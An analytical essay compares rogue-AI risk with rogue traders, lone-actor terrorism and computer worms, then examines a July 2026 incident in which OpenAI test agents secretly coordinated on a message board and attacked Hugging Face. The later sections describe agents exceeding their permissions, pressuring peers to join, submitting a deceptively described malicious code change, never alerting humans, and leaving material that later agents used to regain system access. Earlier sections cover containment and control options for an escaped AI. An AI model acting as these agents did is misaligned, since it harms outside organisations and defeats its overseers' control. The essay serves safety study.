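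At both banks, the evidence was in records that nobody had compared. AI may make such comparisons much easier. Software could check whether every payment matched a real trade, although somebody would still have to act on any mismatch.

Trading losses may be easier for defenders to detect than other kinds of harm because the firm has to pay to cover them. The exchanges kept demanding cash to cover Leeson's losses, so Barings' own accounts contained evidence of them, though its managers misread it. An AI agent that stole data or weakened a security system might not trigger any payments that would reveal the harm.

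The damage at Barings was also limited. The bank lost its independence and some investors lost money, but ING's takeover prevented far greater losses and the wider banking system kept working. These cases are famous because the losses were so large, so they do not show how often trusted units go wrong. They do show that one such unit can destroy its firm, but they are much weaker evidence that it could destroy a whole society. That would depend on whether it controlled something that could cause losses nobody could repair or absorb, such as a power grid or a stock of dangerous viruses.

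Limiting each agent's authority is also not enough if many agents share a fault. If a company lets each of 10,000 agents spend $10,000, one faulty agent can cost it at most $10,000, but a fault in the model they all run on could cost it $100 million. The company would also need a limit on the agents' total spending, enforced by a system that does not run on the same model.

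## Lone attackers: why most are stopped or limited, and what could change that

A lone-actor attack is political, religious or other ideological violence that one person plans and carries out without orders or direct help from a group. Someone who attacks the public alone usually has to find a weapon, learn to use it and avoid arrest in the meantime, whereas a rogue trader gets the means to do damage from his employer.

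Researchers differ on whether someone who acts alone, but with inspiration and support from online networks, counts as a lone actor. The American research organisation CNA noted in *Affiliation Instead of Loneness* (2025) that the idea of the "lone wolf" dates from a time when extremists spread their ideas mainly in print.

### How many attacks succeed

Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) lists 45 terrorist attacks in the EU in 2025. Attackers completed 22 and failed in three, and the authorities foiled the other 20. The completed attacks killed six people. Lone actors, usually armed with a knife, carried out 12 of the 22, including all nine completed jihadist attacks. Those nine killed five people and injured 81. One man who drove a car into a crowd in Munich killed two of the five and injured 57 of the 81.

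The 2025 figures do not show how many foiled plots involved only one person, but those for 2024 give a rough idea. Lone actors were behind 20 of that year's 24 jihadist attacks and plots, according to eucrim's *Europol TE-SAT 2025*, and attackers completed six of the 24. Even if lone actors carried out all six, the authorities foiled 14 of their 20 attempts, or 70%.

According to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), lone actors in the West were three times as likely as groups of two or more to carry out their attack, and they committed 93% of fatal terrorist attacks there over five years. Between 2022 and 2025, the authorities foiled 97% of plots that involved a minor but only 68% of those that involved only adults.

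All these counts have weaknesses. Each EU government decides what to classify as terrorism, and governments do not always report on the same schedule. For example, the EU total for 2023 includes 70 separatist attacks in France, 26 of which took place in 2021 or 2022. The counts also omit people who gave up before anyone discovered their plots, which makes plotters look more successful than they are. Police arrests of some people who would never have gone through with an attack have the opposite effect.

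Lone attackers kill far fewer people than terrorist organisations do. Terrorism of all kinds killed 57 people in the West in 2025, while the world's four deadliest organisations killed 3,869. Most of the victims worldwide lived in countries at war, where organisations can recruit and train with less interference. Lone attackers may dominate in the West partly because the police have made it hard for groups to operate there.

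### How attackers give themselves away

Many lone attackers tell somebody about their extremist beliefs or their plans, which researchers call leakage. In 2014 Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert published a study of 119 people in the United States and Europe who had carried out or planned lone-actor terrorism. In 79% of cases other people knew about the person's commitment to an extremist ideology, and in 64% family or friends knew that the person intended to commit terrorism.

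A change in behaviour can also be a warning, though a less reliable one. RUSI (2016), a defence think tank in London, found such a change in 34% of the lone actors it studied. The figure was 50% for those with religious motives and 15% for those on the far right, so police who relied on this sign would miss most of the far-right group.

The figures on leakage probably make prevention look easier than it is. Gill's sample includes plotters who never carried out an attack, and the police may have caught some of them because they talked. Most people who say alarming things never attack anyone. Britain's Prevent programme, which tries to steer people away from terrorism, received 8,778 referrals in the year to March 2025. If ten of those people would otherwise have become attackers, officials would have had to identify about one person in every 878 referred.

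People may also have less time to notice that someone is radicalising. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that radicalisation took an average of 18 months in 2005 and 13 months in 2016, and that it can now take only weeks.

A rogue AI would have no family to confide in, and it might lack the anger or desire for recognition that leads people to reveal their plans. It might still write its plans down, because many AI systems work through problems in text. Operators could discover those plans if they could see the text and the system had not learned to leave out the incriminating parts.

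### Why working alone is both a protection and a handicap

A group has more labor, money and skills than one person, but each extra member might talk, make a mistake or be an informer. If each member independently has a 20% chance of exposing the plot, a lone plotter stays hidden 80% of the time and a group of six only 26% of the time. The lone plotter is about three times as likely to get as far as an attack.

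Which of these effects is larger seems to depend on the police. In a 2017 article, *Deadlier in the U.S.?*, the political scientist Brian Phillips compared attacks in 15 developed countries between 1970 and 2010. Attacks by organisations were generally deadlier than attacks by individuals, but in the United States attacks by individuals were deadlier. Phillips had predicted this, reasoning that strong counterterrorism hampers organisations more than it hampers people working alone.

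Human attackers therefore have to choose between being hard to detect and being highly capable. Large human conspiracies fail mainly because someone informs on them. An AI that could copy itself might avoid this trade-off, because it could get the labour of a large group without recruiting anyone who might inform on it. The copies would still have to communicate and use computers, and defenders could look for signs of both.

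### The worst case so far in Europe

On 22 July 2011 Anders Behring Breivik set off a van bomb outside government offices in Oslo, killing eight people. He then went to the island of Utøya, dressed as a police officer, and killed 69 more at a political youth camp. He had prepared for years and rented a farm so he could buy large amounts of fertiliser without attracting attention.

Norway's official inquiry concluded in August 2012 that the government could have prevented the bombing by carrying out security measures it had already approved, and that the police could realistically have reached Utøya sooner. A witness gave the police Breivik's description and car registration number within minutes of the explosion, but they were slow to pass the information on. Officers later overloaded the boat taking them to the island, and it broke down. The inquiry also concluded that the security service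 might have noticed Breivik beforehand if it had worked better, but found no grounds to say that the service should have stopped him.

The shooting lasted more than an hour, and Breivik killed almost one person a minute, so stopping him even ten minutes sooner would probably have saved several lives. As at Knight Capital, much of the damage depended on the response time. But Breivik could be in only one place at a time, and he surrendered once armed police reached him. Software could attack many targets at once.

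### When one death changes a country

Killing a national leader is the clearest way for one person to affect a whole state. The effect of an assassination is hard to measure because attempts are more likely in countries already in trouble. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken addressed this problem in *Hit or Miss?* (2009) by comparing attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed. Once an attacker has fired a gun or planted a bomb, success depends largely on luck. In November 1939, for example, the carpenter Georg Elser, working alone, hid a bomb in a Munich beer hall where Hitler was due to speak, but Hitler left 13 minutes before it exploded. Because luck plays such a large part, countries where the leader died should otherwise resemble those where the leader survived.

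Jones and Olken collected 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59, or about one in five, killed the leader. Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after a failed attempt on one, and signs of this difference remained ten years later. Killing democratic leaders had no comparable effect on institutions. Assassinations also seemed to intensify small conflicts already under way.

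The data include attempts by groups, so they do not measure how often lone assassins succeed. They do show that a single death can change how a country is governed. The effect depends on how the country was organised beforehand, because an autocracy concentrates power in one person, while a democracy has rules for replacing its leader. An AI system that controlled much of a country's economy or defences would be a similar point of weakness. A rogue AI that could take over or disable that system might not need to defeat the whole society.

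Still, the average effect on autocracies was a shift towards democracy, though most did not become democratic. None of these effects came close to destroying a society.

### If mass destruction became easy

Lone attackers may do limited harm because they lack the means to do more. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if that changed. Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only large organisations can produce. He imagines that physicists had instead discovered a way for anyone to set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Until physicists did the research, nobody knew that this was impossible.

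Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world gets much better at preventing crime and at governing itself globally. People's motives vary so widely, he argues, that at least a few would use such destructive technology even if it badly harmed them too. He thinks nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim to know that it is true.

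Even a small number of such people could be enough. Suppose one person in a million, or 8,000 people worldwide, wants to cause mass destruction, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 55% a year. If the police stopped 97% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, the same share that they foil of plots involving minors, the chance would fall to 2.4% a year. Over ten years, it would still be about 21%.

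These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Bostrom takes extreme measures seriously. For example, he considers having everybody wear a device with cameras and microphones, which software would monitor for signs of an attack. He acknowledges that a government could use such a system to entrench a tyranny, which could itself be a catastrophe.

Bengio applied similar reasoning to AI in 2023. Few people want to kill on a huge scale, and those who do generally lack the means. If instructions for building a rogue AI became public and the computing power became cheap enough, a few such people, or even one, might be able to build it and tell it to destroy humanity. A nuclear bomb takes a lot of money and expertise and destroys only one city or region. Bengio thought that falling hardware prices and freely available models would make AI easier to misuse, though he did not think the AI of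 the time was capable enough for such an attack.

This is a good argument that somebody would eventually build a rogue AI if it became easy. It doesn't settle whether that AI would defeat the AIs that governments and companies had by then. This is Krueger's question again, except that the rogue AI has been told to do harm and there may be many attempts.

### Whether defences can keep up

The natural reply to Bostrom and Bengio is that policing and defensive technology improve too, and there is some evidence for this. Instructions for making bombs have been online for decades, yet eight of the nine completed jihadist attacks in the EU in 2025 were stabbings. The internet also exposes plotters. Europol describes two young men in Belgium who tried to make explosives and were detected because they had searched online for instructions.

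Jihadists continued to discuss complex attacks in 2025, but a lack of experience and contacts held them back. A capable AI could make up for much of this by answering questions and correcting mistakes as an experienced accomplice would. Europol reports that some extremists already use AI for preliminary research when preparing attacks, and it expects technology to make complex attacks easier.

An attacker who asks a company's AI for help also reveals his plans to the company, which could alert the police. This new kind of leakage might expose people who tell nobody else, but not someone who runs a freely available model on his own computer. How well this defence works therefore depends partly on whether the most dangerous capabilities are available in models anyone can download.

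Defences also have to improve in proportion to the harm that one attack can do. If the worst attack becomes a thousand times as deadly and better policing prevents 90% of attacks, the expected number of deaths is still a hundred times as high. Policing alone can't easily make up that difference, so much of the reduction would have to come from measures that limit the damage after an attack, such as vaccines against an engineered virus or backup systems for a power grid. The Norwegian inquiry showed that governments do not always put in place even the protections they have approved.

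Hinton's remark that an attacker has to succeed only once applies here too, so the reply is weakest where a single success would be irreversible. No lone attacker has come close to such a success, but this is limited reassurance if the main obstacle has been a lack of means.

### Neighbours who inform

A lone attacker lives among people who might report him, and a rogue AI agent may work among other agents that could report it. Chassang compares rogue agents to insurgents, small groups that plan ahead and depend on staying hidden in a much larger population. Writers on counterinsurgency have long stressed that civilians living around insurgents know things the government does not. Those civilians may be more willing to share this information if the government protects them and provides services they value.

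No central monitor could observe every interaction among a large population of AI agents, but the agents themselves observe many of them. Chassang suggests training agents to recognise misconduct in others, keep the evidence and report it clearly to people or to other agents. This goes further than training each agent to refuse to misbehave, because an agent that refuses to join an attack but tells nobody gives the defenders no warning, like a neighbour who keeps quiet. He also thinks the duty to report could stay the same when the agents' other goals change.

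A larger population of AI agents would have more potential witnesses, as with honeybee workers, but agents running on the same model might all miss the same misconduct.

The comparison with insurgents suggests other ways such a system could fail. Informers sometimes denounce personal rivals, and a rogue agent could likewise file false reports to discredit honest agents or make true reports harder to find. Insurgents also threaten civilians or win them over, and a rogue agent might persuade the agents around it to join it instead of reporting it.

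## Computer worms: software that outran its defenders

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help, so unlike a lone attacker, it can be in thousands of places at once. It is the closest historical case to a rogue AI that copies itself, because it spreads over the same networks and faces many of the same defenders. Some worms have infected most of the vulnerable computers before anyone could respond, but none has brought down the internet for long.

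### Three outbreaks

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the first worm to spread widely across the internet. He apparently meant it to spread quietly, but it infected the same machines repeatedly until they were almost too slow to use. It reached several thousand computers. The common figure of 6,000, about a tenth of those then connected, began as a rough guess.

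No organisation was responsible for handling such an emergency, so programmers at Berkeley, MIT and other universities took copies of the worm apart and began sending out fixes within about a day. Many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, so they could not receive the emailed fixes. Morris and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was so clogged that it arrived too late to help. In *Santa Fe city government computers knocked out by worm*, a discussion on a network operators' mailing list, one contributor noted that administrators eventually removed the Morris worm completely, whereas most later worms have persisted.

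Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003, was far faster. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected computers initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected computer becomes 75,000 in a little over two minutes. The same team's *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) reports that growth slowed after about three minutes because the worm's traffic had clogged the networks. Within ten minutes it had infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers. The team counted about 75,000 infected machines and thought the true number was higher.

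People responded quickly by human standards. Within an hour, many sites were blocking the worm's traffic. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable computer was already infected. The congestion caused flight cancellations and cash machine failures, and it also made the worm obvious. Moore and colleagues think that if Slammer had stopped spreading after ten minutes, people would have needed hours or days to identify the attack and might never have found many of the infected machines.

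Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, spread more slowly but infected millions of computers. Each one checked a new list of 250 web addresses every day for instructions from the worm's unknown creators. Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that manage web addresses formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked the addresses before the creators could use them. The creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across the domains of more than 100 countries. The group persuaded most of those countries to help block them.

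Conficker's creators still got some instructions through by passing them directly between infected computers, and in April 2009 some machines began installing software for sending spam and selling fake antivirus programs. In its own review, published in 2011, the group said its main success was keeping the creators from controlling most of the network, and its biggest failure was not getting the infected computers cleaned. Millions still carried the worm. The containment worked largely because Conficker had to wait for orders, which a rogue AI that could make its own decisions on each machine would not have to do.

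### How fast and how widely defenders must act

After the Code Red worm infected almost 360,000 computers in July 2001, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated what it would have taken to contain it. In *Internet Quarantine*, they assumed that every infected computer tried ten random internet addresses a second. There are about 4.3 billion (2^32) possible addresses, so with 360,000 vulnerable computers, about one try in 12,000 would reach a vulnerable computer. An infected computer would therefore take about 20 minutes on average to infect another.

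That figure sets the deadline for a defence that blocks infected computers one by one. If everyone blocks each computer within 20 minutes of its infection, each infected computer infects fewer than one other on average (R is below 1), and the outbreak dies out. With any longer delay, the worm eventually infects every vulnerable computer. With a two-hour delay, this takes less than a day.

Defenders have more time if they can recognise the worm's traffic. Once the worm is first detected, a description of it lets everybody block every copy. In the simulations, this kept infections to 1% of vulnerable computers as long as defenders acted within two hours of the start, while the worm was still rare. But a worm that kept changing its form could require a separate description for each infected computer, and defenders would again face the 20-minute deadline.

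Defenders have less time to stop faster worms. At 100 tries a second, holding infections to 10% required blocking individual computers within three minutes or recognising the worm's traffic within 18 minutes. At 1,000 tries a second, even traffic recognition had to work within two minutes. Slammer averaged about 4,000 tries a second but had fewer computers to infect, so it would have spread at roughly the same rate as this last simulated worm, for which a one-hour response would have been about 30 times too slow.

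These deadlines assume that every computer takes part in the defence. When the team added a map of the real internet, the 100 largest networks could block the worm on about 99% of the routes between vulnerable computers. A worm making 100 attempts a second could still infect 18% of the vulnerable computers within a day, however fast the defenders reacted. Blocking did not clean infected computers, so they kept trying until they found an open route. If defenders block 99% of the attempts of a worm that would otherwise double every 1.4 minutes, it still doubles about every 2.3 hours, or ten times a day.

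Which defenders took part mattered more than how many. With a two-hour response to the original Code Red, the 40 largest networks kept infections below 5% of vulnerable computers. When a random 75% of all networks protected only their own customers, more than 25% of vulnerable computers became infected. A few large cloud companies might similarly do more to contain a rogue AI than thousands of small firms, if the AI had to pass through the large companies' systems.

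In practice, people patched far too slowly to meet these deadlines. Moore and colleagues report that it took 16 days for most computers infected by Code Red to get a fix for the underlying flaw, and that thousands still lacked it after six weeks. Slammer used a flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix months before the outbreak. Automatic updates have since made patching faster, but somebody still has to find the flaw and write the fix.

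### A worm released to remove a worm

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster began spreading among Windows computers. About a week later somebody released another, known as Welchia or Nachi, which broke into vulnerable computers, removed Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's fix. It was set to delete itself in 2004.

Welchia removed Blaster from many machines, but it flooded networks with traffic as it searched for more computers to repair. Among other systems, it disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks and the US Navy's internal network. Its author may have meant well, but had not asked the networks' owners for permission or tested what thousands of copies would do to them. A defender that copies itself can therefore become a second outbreak even when it works as intended.

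### What could people do about an AI that had already spread?

Vermeer (2025) considers defensive worms as one option in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND. The paper assumes that a rogue AI is spreading around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. It examines what the United States could do at short notice without other countries' help.

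"Digital vermin" would be programs that copied themselves onto as many computers as possible and used up the processing power the rogue AI needed. They would have to adapt quickly enough to survive the AI's attempts to remove them. Ideally they would have an off switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it. Digital vermin would deliberately take computing power from everyone, whereas the disruption Welchia caused was accidental.

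A "hunter-killer" AI would instead look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them, much like LeCun's police. It would have to be capable enough to win while staying under human control. Vermeer thinks these requirements may conflict, since the restrictions that keep it safe could also make it lose. Its main advantage would be computing power. Operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal what it could from scattered machines. This advantage supports LeCun's argument only if the rogue AI has not already taken over a data centre or earned enough to rent one.

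Shutting down the internet would be hard because it has few central points of failure. One option is to shut down the root servers, which sit at the top of the system for translating website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them are American. But stored copies of the address records would keep most of the system working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the network would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Even a successful shutdown would leave existing copies of the AI running, and people would have to coordinate their removal without the internet, a problem the universities faced on a small scale in 1988.

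The most extreme option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth to create electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The pulses might disable the power grids people depend on but miss many computers shielded by buildings. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

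Vermeer concludes that none of these options is reliable, that AI tools look relatively more promising but are highly speculative, and that governments should focus on prevention and on planning with other countries in advance. This seems right for the late stage he describes. But he deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which could work well while a rogue AI was still in a few known places. His pessimism therefore doesn't show that every response would fail, but it is a reason to respond early.

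### Finding out who is responsible

An early response also requires knowing what is happening. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which current and former officials, analysts and others played the president's national security advisers. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later, investigators attributed it to AI agents that had escaped control and spread around the world.

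The players' preferred responses depended on whom they blamed, and some were incompatible. They wanted to prepare for conflict around Taiwan if China was responsible, but wanted China's rapid help in securing networks if it was a rogue AI. Guam lost decades because biologists suspected pesticides and disease before they suspected the snake. Wrongly blaming China could be worse, since it might start a war with a country whose help the defenders needed.

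The players identified some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they doubted that the government could shut down selected systems quickly, and they did not know which to shut down first. They also wanted backup systems, secure ways to communicate and a prearranged channel to China.

Many players thought an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible. That is weak evidence about a real outbreak, because the scenario assumed the agents had already spread around the world before the players learned what the agents were. The players' doubts about shutting systems down are more informative, because they arose in all four runs before the players knew a rogue AI was responsible. The week's delay also matters, because a line that doubled only once every ten hours would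 grow more than 100,000-fold in that time.

### Why worms never destroyed the internet

Two weeks before Slammer appeared, *The Phoenix Recovery System* (Junqueira, Bhagwan and colleagues, 2003) warned of an "Internet catastrophe" in which a worm would destroy data on a large share of all connected computers. Nothing on that scale has happened. More generally, *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) argues that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations, though AI may change the factors that have limited them.

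One reason is that most worms behave in a fixed way. Every copy of Slammer sent the same small message through a channel that few people needed, so networks could block it without blocking much else. Moore and colleagues note that if Slammer had used ordinary web traffic, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm did. A capable AI could detect that a channel was blocked and switch to another, including one that defenders could not block without serious harm.

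A second reason is that the same patch works everywhere. Once a computer has it, no copy of the worm can use that flaw against it. A patch would stop an AI from using that flaw too, but the AI could look for others or trick someone into letting it in. Defenders would need to find and fix flaws faster than the AI found new ones. They might manage this if they had equally capable AI and could test their own software in advance.

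The aims of the worms' creators also limited the damage. Morris does not seem to have wanted to damage anything, and Conficker's creators apparently wanted to make money, which required working computers. Nobody knows what Slammer's creators wanted. According to a 2003 announcement from the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC), the computer scientist Nicholas Weaver said that a slightly larger version could have erased infected machines' hard drives. A rogue AI might have much larger aims. It would still have a reason to keep the internet working while it depended on it, but that would protect the infrastructure more than the people who use it.

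A worm can be much smaller than an AI, which makes it easier to spread. Slammer was only 376 bytes and could run on any computer it infected. If an AI's weights took up 500 gigabytes, sending one copy over a connection of one gigabit per second would take more than an hour, and few computers could run it. If each copy sent out one new copy at a time, the number of copies could not double every few seconds. The AI could instead write a small worm that spread quickly and control it remotely, but defenders could then try to cut the worm off from the AI, as the working group cut Conficker off from its creators.

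## AI agents in 2026: defection that spread by persuasion

A computer worm has to copy itself to spread, but in July 2026 misconduct spread among OpenAI's agents without any copying, because thousands of agents were already running and many joined in. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

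The fullest account of how the agents behaved is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for six days. They studied the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning agents wrote down as they worked. METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates METR could study and could remove non-public information from the report.

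### From one request for help to 1,200 agents

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can find and exploit software flaws. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

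On 8 July an agent concluded that it could not solve its task as instructed and left a request for ideas where other agents could read it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. The number of agents doubled about every half-hour on average during that time, then grew more slowly to reach 76 after six hours. Many of the rest joined after OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. OpenAI was unknowingly supplying new recruits, much as the South African beekeepers kept bringing parasitic bees new hosts.

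The agent that started this message board probably wasn't essential. Other agents had set up a separate board, unknown to it, about five hours earlier. Agents in OpenAI's training runs had been leaving each other notes since 12 May. On 6 July OpenAI's engineers erased an earlier board while repairing the service that hosted it, and new ones appeared within about two days. Stopping the first defector would therefore have gained little time.

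The agents may have kept reinventing the board because of their training. OpenAI trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and some of that training took place while the earlier board was in use. The company found that unauthorised communication became more common during one training run. If training had taught the model to look for other agents, erasing the messages would not have removed that tendency.

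### How the agents recruited each other

The founding agent passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newer agent organised hundreds of others. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board, and many recipients passed on parts of theirs. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to the newer agent.

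It also appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own scores but might help the rest. One recruiter argued that its target had already spoiled its own chances and could save hundreds of others. The target wavered in its written reasoning before deciding to run the experiment, though METR did not confirm that it did so. In a case that OpenAI describes, an agent paused because it recognised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

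Direct pressure of this kind explains only part of the attack. Early on 11 July, an agent announced that it had found a way to get data out of Hugging Face. The share of agents on the board that took part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. The model classified 97 as trying to learn how the test was scored, but only 25 as having an assignment from another agent and 21 as trying to help the others. METR did not check these classifications closely, but they suggest that most agents joined because another agent had found something useful for a goal they already had.

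The hope was based on a mistake. The agents had already found answers that would have passed, but they believed a scorer would also check their methods. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check methods, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Hundreds of agents acted on the same false belief, much as Leeson's managers and rivals all assumed he had balanced his trades.

Some agents also saw the others' participation as a reason to join. One wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the scope of its task, then continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. If each new participant makes others more likely to join, an attack can grow slowly at first and then very fast.

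The figure of over 90% covers 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, so it does not mean that 90% of OpenAI's agents would attack a company. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, for example, the 1,200 on the board were 6% of them. Most of the others do not seem to have found the board, so they neither joined nor refused.

These records are hard to reconcile with LeCun's view that the agents did exactly what people asked of them. The agents were trying to pass the test, as OpenAI wanted. But their instructions allowed them to use only one specified flaw in each program, and many of them wrote that they didn't have permission to attack Hugging Face.

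Recruitment, which Chassang likens to bacteria passing genes to one another, also avoids the delay of sending a large model's weights to another computer. A request for help takes a moment to send, and the agents that read it are already running on computers.

The misconduct also outlasted the agents that began it. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of part of OpenAI's systems. Shutting down every agent that had taken part would not have been enough to stop it while their notes remained.

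### Who refused, and whether anyone raised the alarm

METR describes one agent that refused to take part because it inferred from another agent's uploads that the activity was malicious. A few others took part but set limits. One kept investigating Hugging Face's systems but decided not to delete or restart any of its machines. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. An agent, apparently the one whose discovery had started the attack, vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person.

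No agent warned a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some of them reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had nobody to report to, and none looked for a way to do it. One agent called for urgent action after it saw an exposed security key, but it posted the call to the message board.

If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of warning someone, the chance of them all staying silent would have been about 1 in 170,000. Either each agent's chance was far below 1%, or something they had in common kept them all quiet. Nearly all of them ran on one model and had the same kind of task, so whatever made one agent unlikely to report probably applied to the rest. Having 1,200 agents therefore made a warning little more likely than having one. The few that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol added little independence, since even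 models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

The agents' silence is weaker evidence about what they would do if reporting were easy, because they had been told to solve a task and had no obvious person to tell. It therefore isn't a fair test of Chassang's suggestion that developers train agents to report misconduct, as civilians might report insurgents. A developer could test this by planting evidence of misconduct, giving only some agents a clear way to contact a human, and comparing how often agents in each group reported it.

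METR's own investigation offers a hint about whether models shield each other. METR had too much material to read, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent-looking description, and the model's analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, partly because the attacker had approval from the message board. METR saw no evidence that either analysis agent was deliberately protecting the attacker. But an honest reviewer could make the same error by adopting the attacker's point of view, and it would mislead the people relying on it just as much.

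### How long detection took

Hugging Face was the first to detect the attack. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort security signals, and connecting those signals revealed the intrusion, according to SecurityBrief UK. The company cut off the attackers on 13 July, two days after the attack began in earnest. It made the attack public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before anyone had said whose agents were responsible.

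It is unclear how much this response limited the damage. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the attack's most important coordinators. METR does not know why, but thinks something outside the agents probably shut them down. The attack had therefore lost most of its force before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

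OpenAI took longer, although it had more warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The dates in OpenAI's technical report show how these signs accumulated.

| Date | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
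| 27 June | An alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were using a board, but the staff on duty advised that the test could continue |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity caused an outage, and engineers rebuilt the service without their leaders realising what the board meant |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |
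| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

Eleven days passed between the first message on the main board and the alert of 19 July. More than 50 agents had joined within three hours, so even a response on the first day would have met an organised group. But a response to the June alert could have prevented the attack. As at Barings, people inside the organisation had seen the evidence, but those with the authority to act did not understand it.

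### How often agents break out

The Hugging Face attack is a single event, so it can't be used to estimate how often such behavior occurs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, provided a better basis for an estimate in August 2026, when it reported that agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. At 8%, a laboratory that did 50 such runs would have about a 98% chance of seeing at least one with an unsanctioned action.

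These runs were artificial tests of hacking, in which an agent has reasons to probe computer systems that it would not have while booking a flight or editing a report. The 8% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to AI agents in general. An unsanctioned action also isn't necessarily harmful or an attempt to evade correction.

A rate per run also leaves out recruitment. In the Hugging Face incident, very few of the tens of thousands of agents had to start a message board, because the others only had to find it. A developer that tests agents one at a time and sees almost none begin an attack can't conclude that a large group of them would be safe. It would also have to measure how readily an agent joins an attack that others have begun.

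According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. Estimating how often incidents happen also requires counting the runs in which nothing went wrong, which good logs would make possible.

### Can agents enforce rules on one another?

Chassang tested this idea in a farming simulation, described in the October 2026 version of his paper. Its agents can trade with each other, share their output with humans, or use that output to expand. New agents inherit written principles from earlier ones. Agents that share with humans have less left for expansion, so selection tends to favour principles that neglect people.

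He compares three forms of enforcement among the agents, which he calls plain, norm and pragmatic. The aligned share of the population was 21.6% under plain enforcement, 26.7% under norm and 33.0% under pragmatic, and it was still declining in all three cases when these figures were taken.

The difference between pragmatic and plain enforcement can be expressed as a delay. If aligned agents multiplied 5% more slowly than the others in every round, a population that was 33.0% aligned would fall to 21.6% in about 11 rounds. On that assumption, pragmatic enforcement would delay the decline by about 11 rounds, which is useful if people act in that time.

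The simulation also assumes that agents can read each other's principles. This makes enforcement much easier than it is for honeybees, which must judge an egg by its scent. Real agents might hide their principles or display false ones. Even an agent's true principles might not predict what it does. The ExploitGym agents' instructions allowed them to use only one specified flaw, but hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face anyway.

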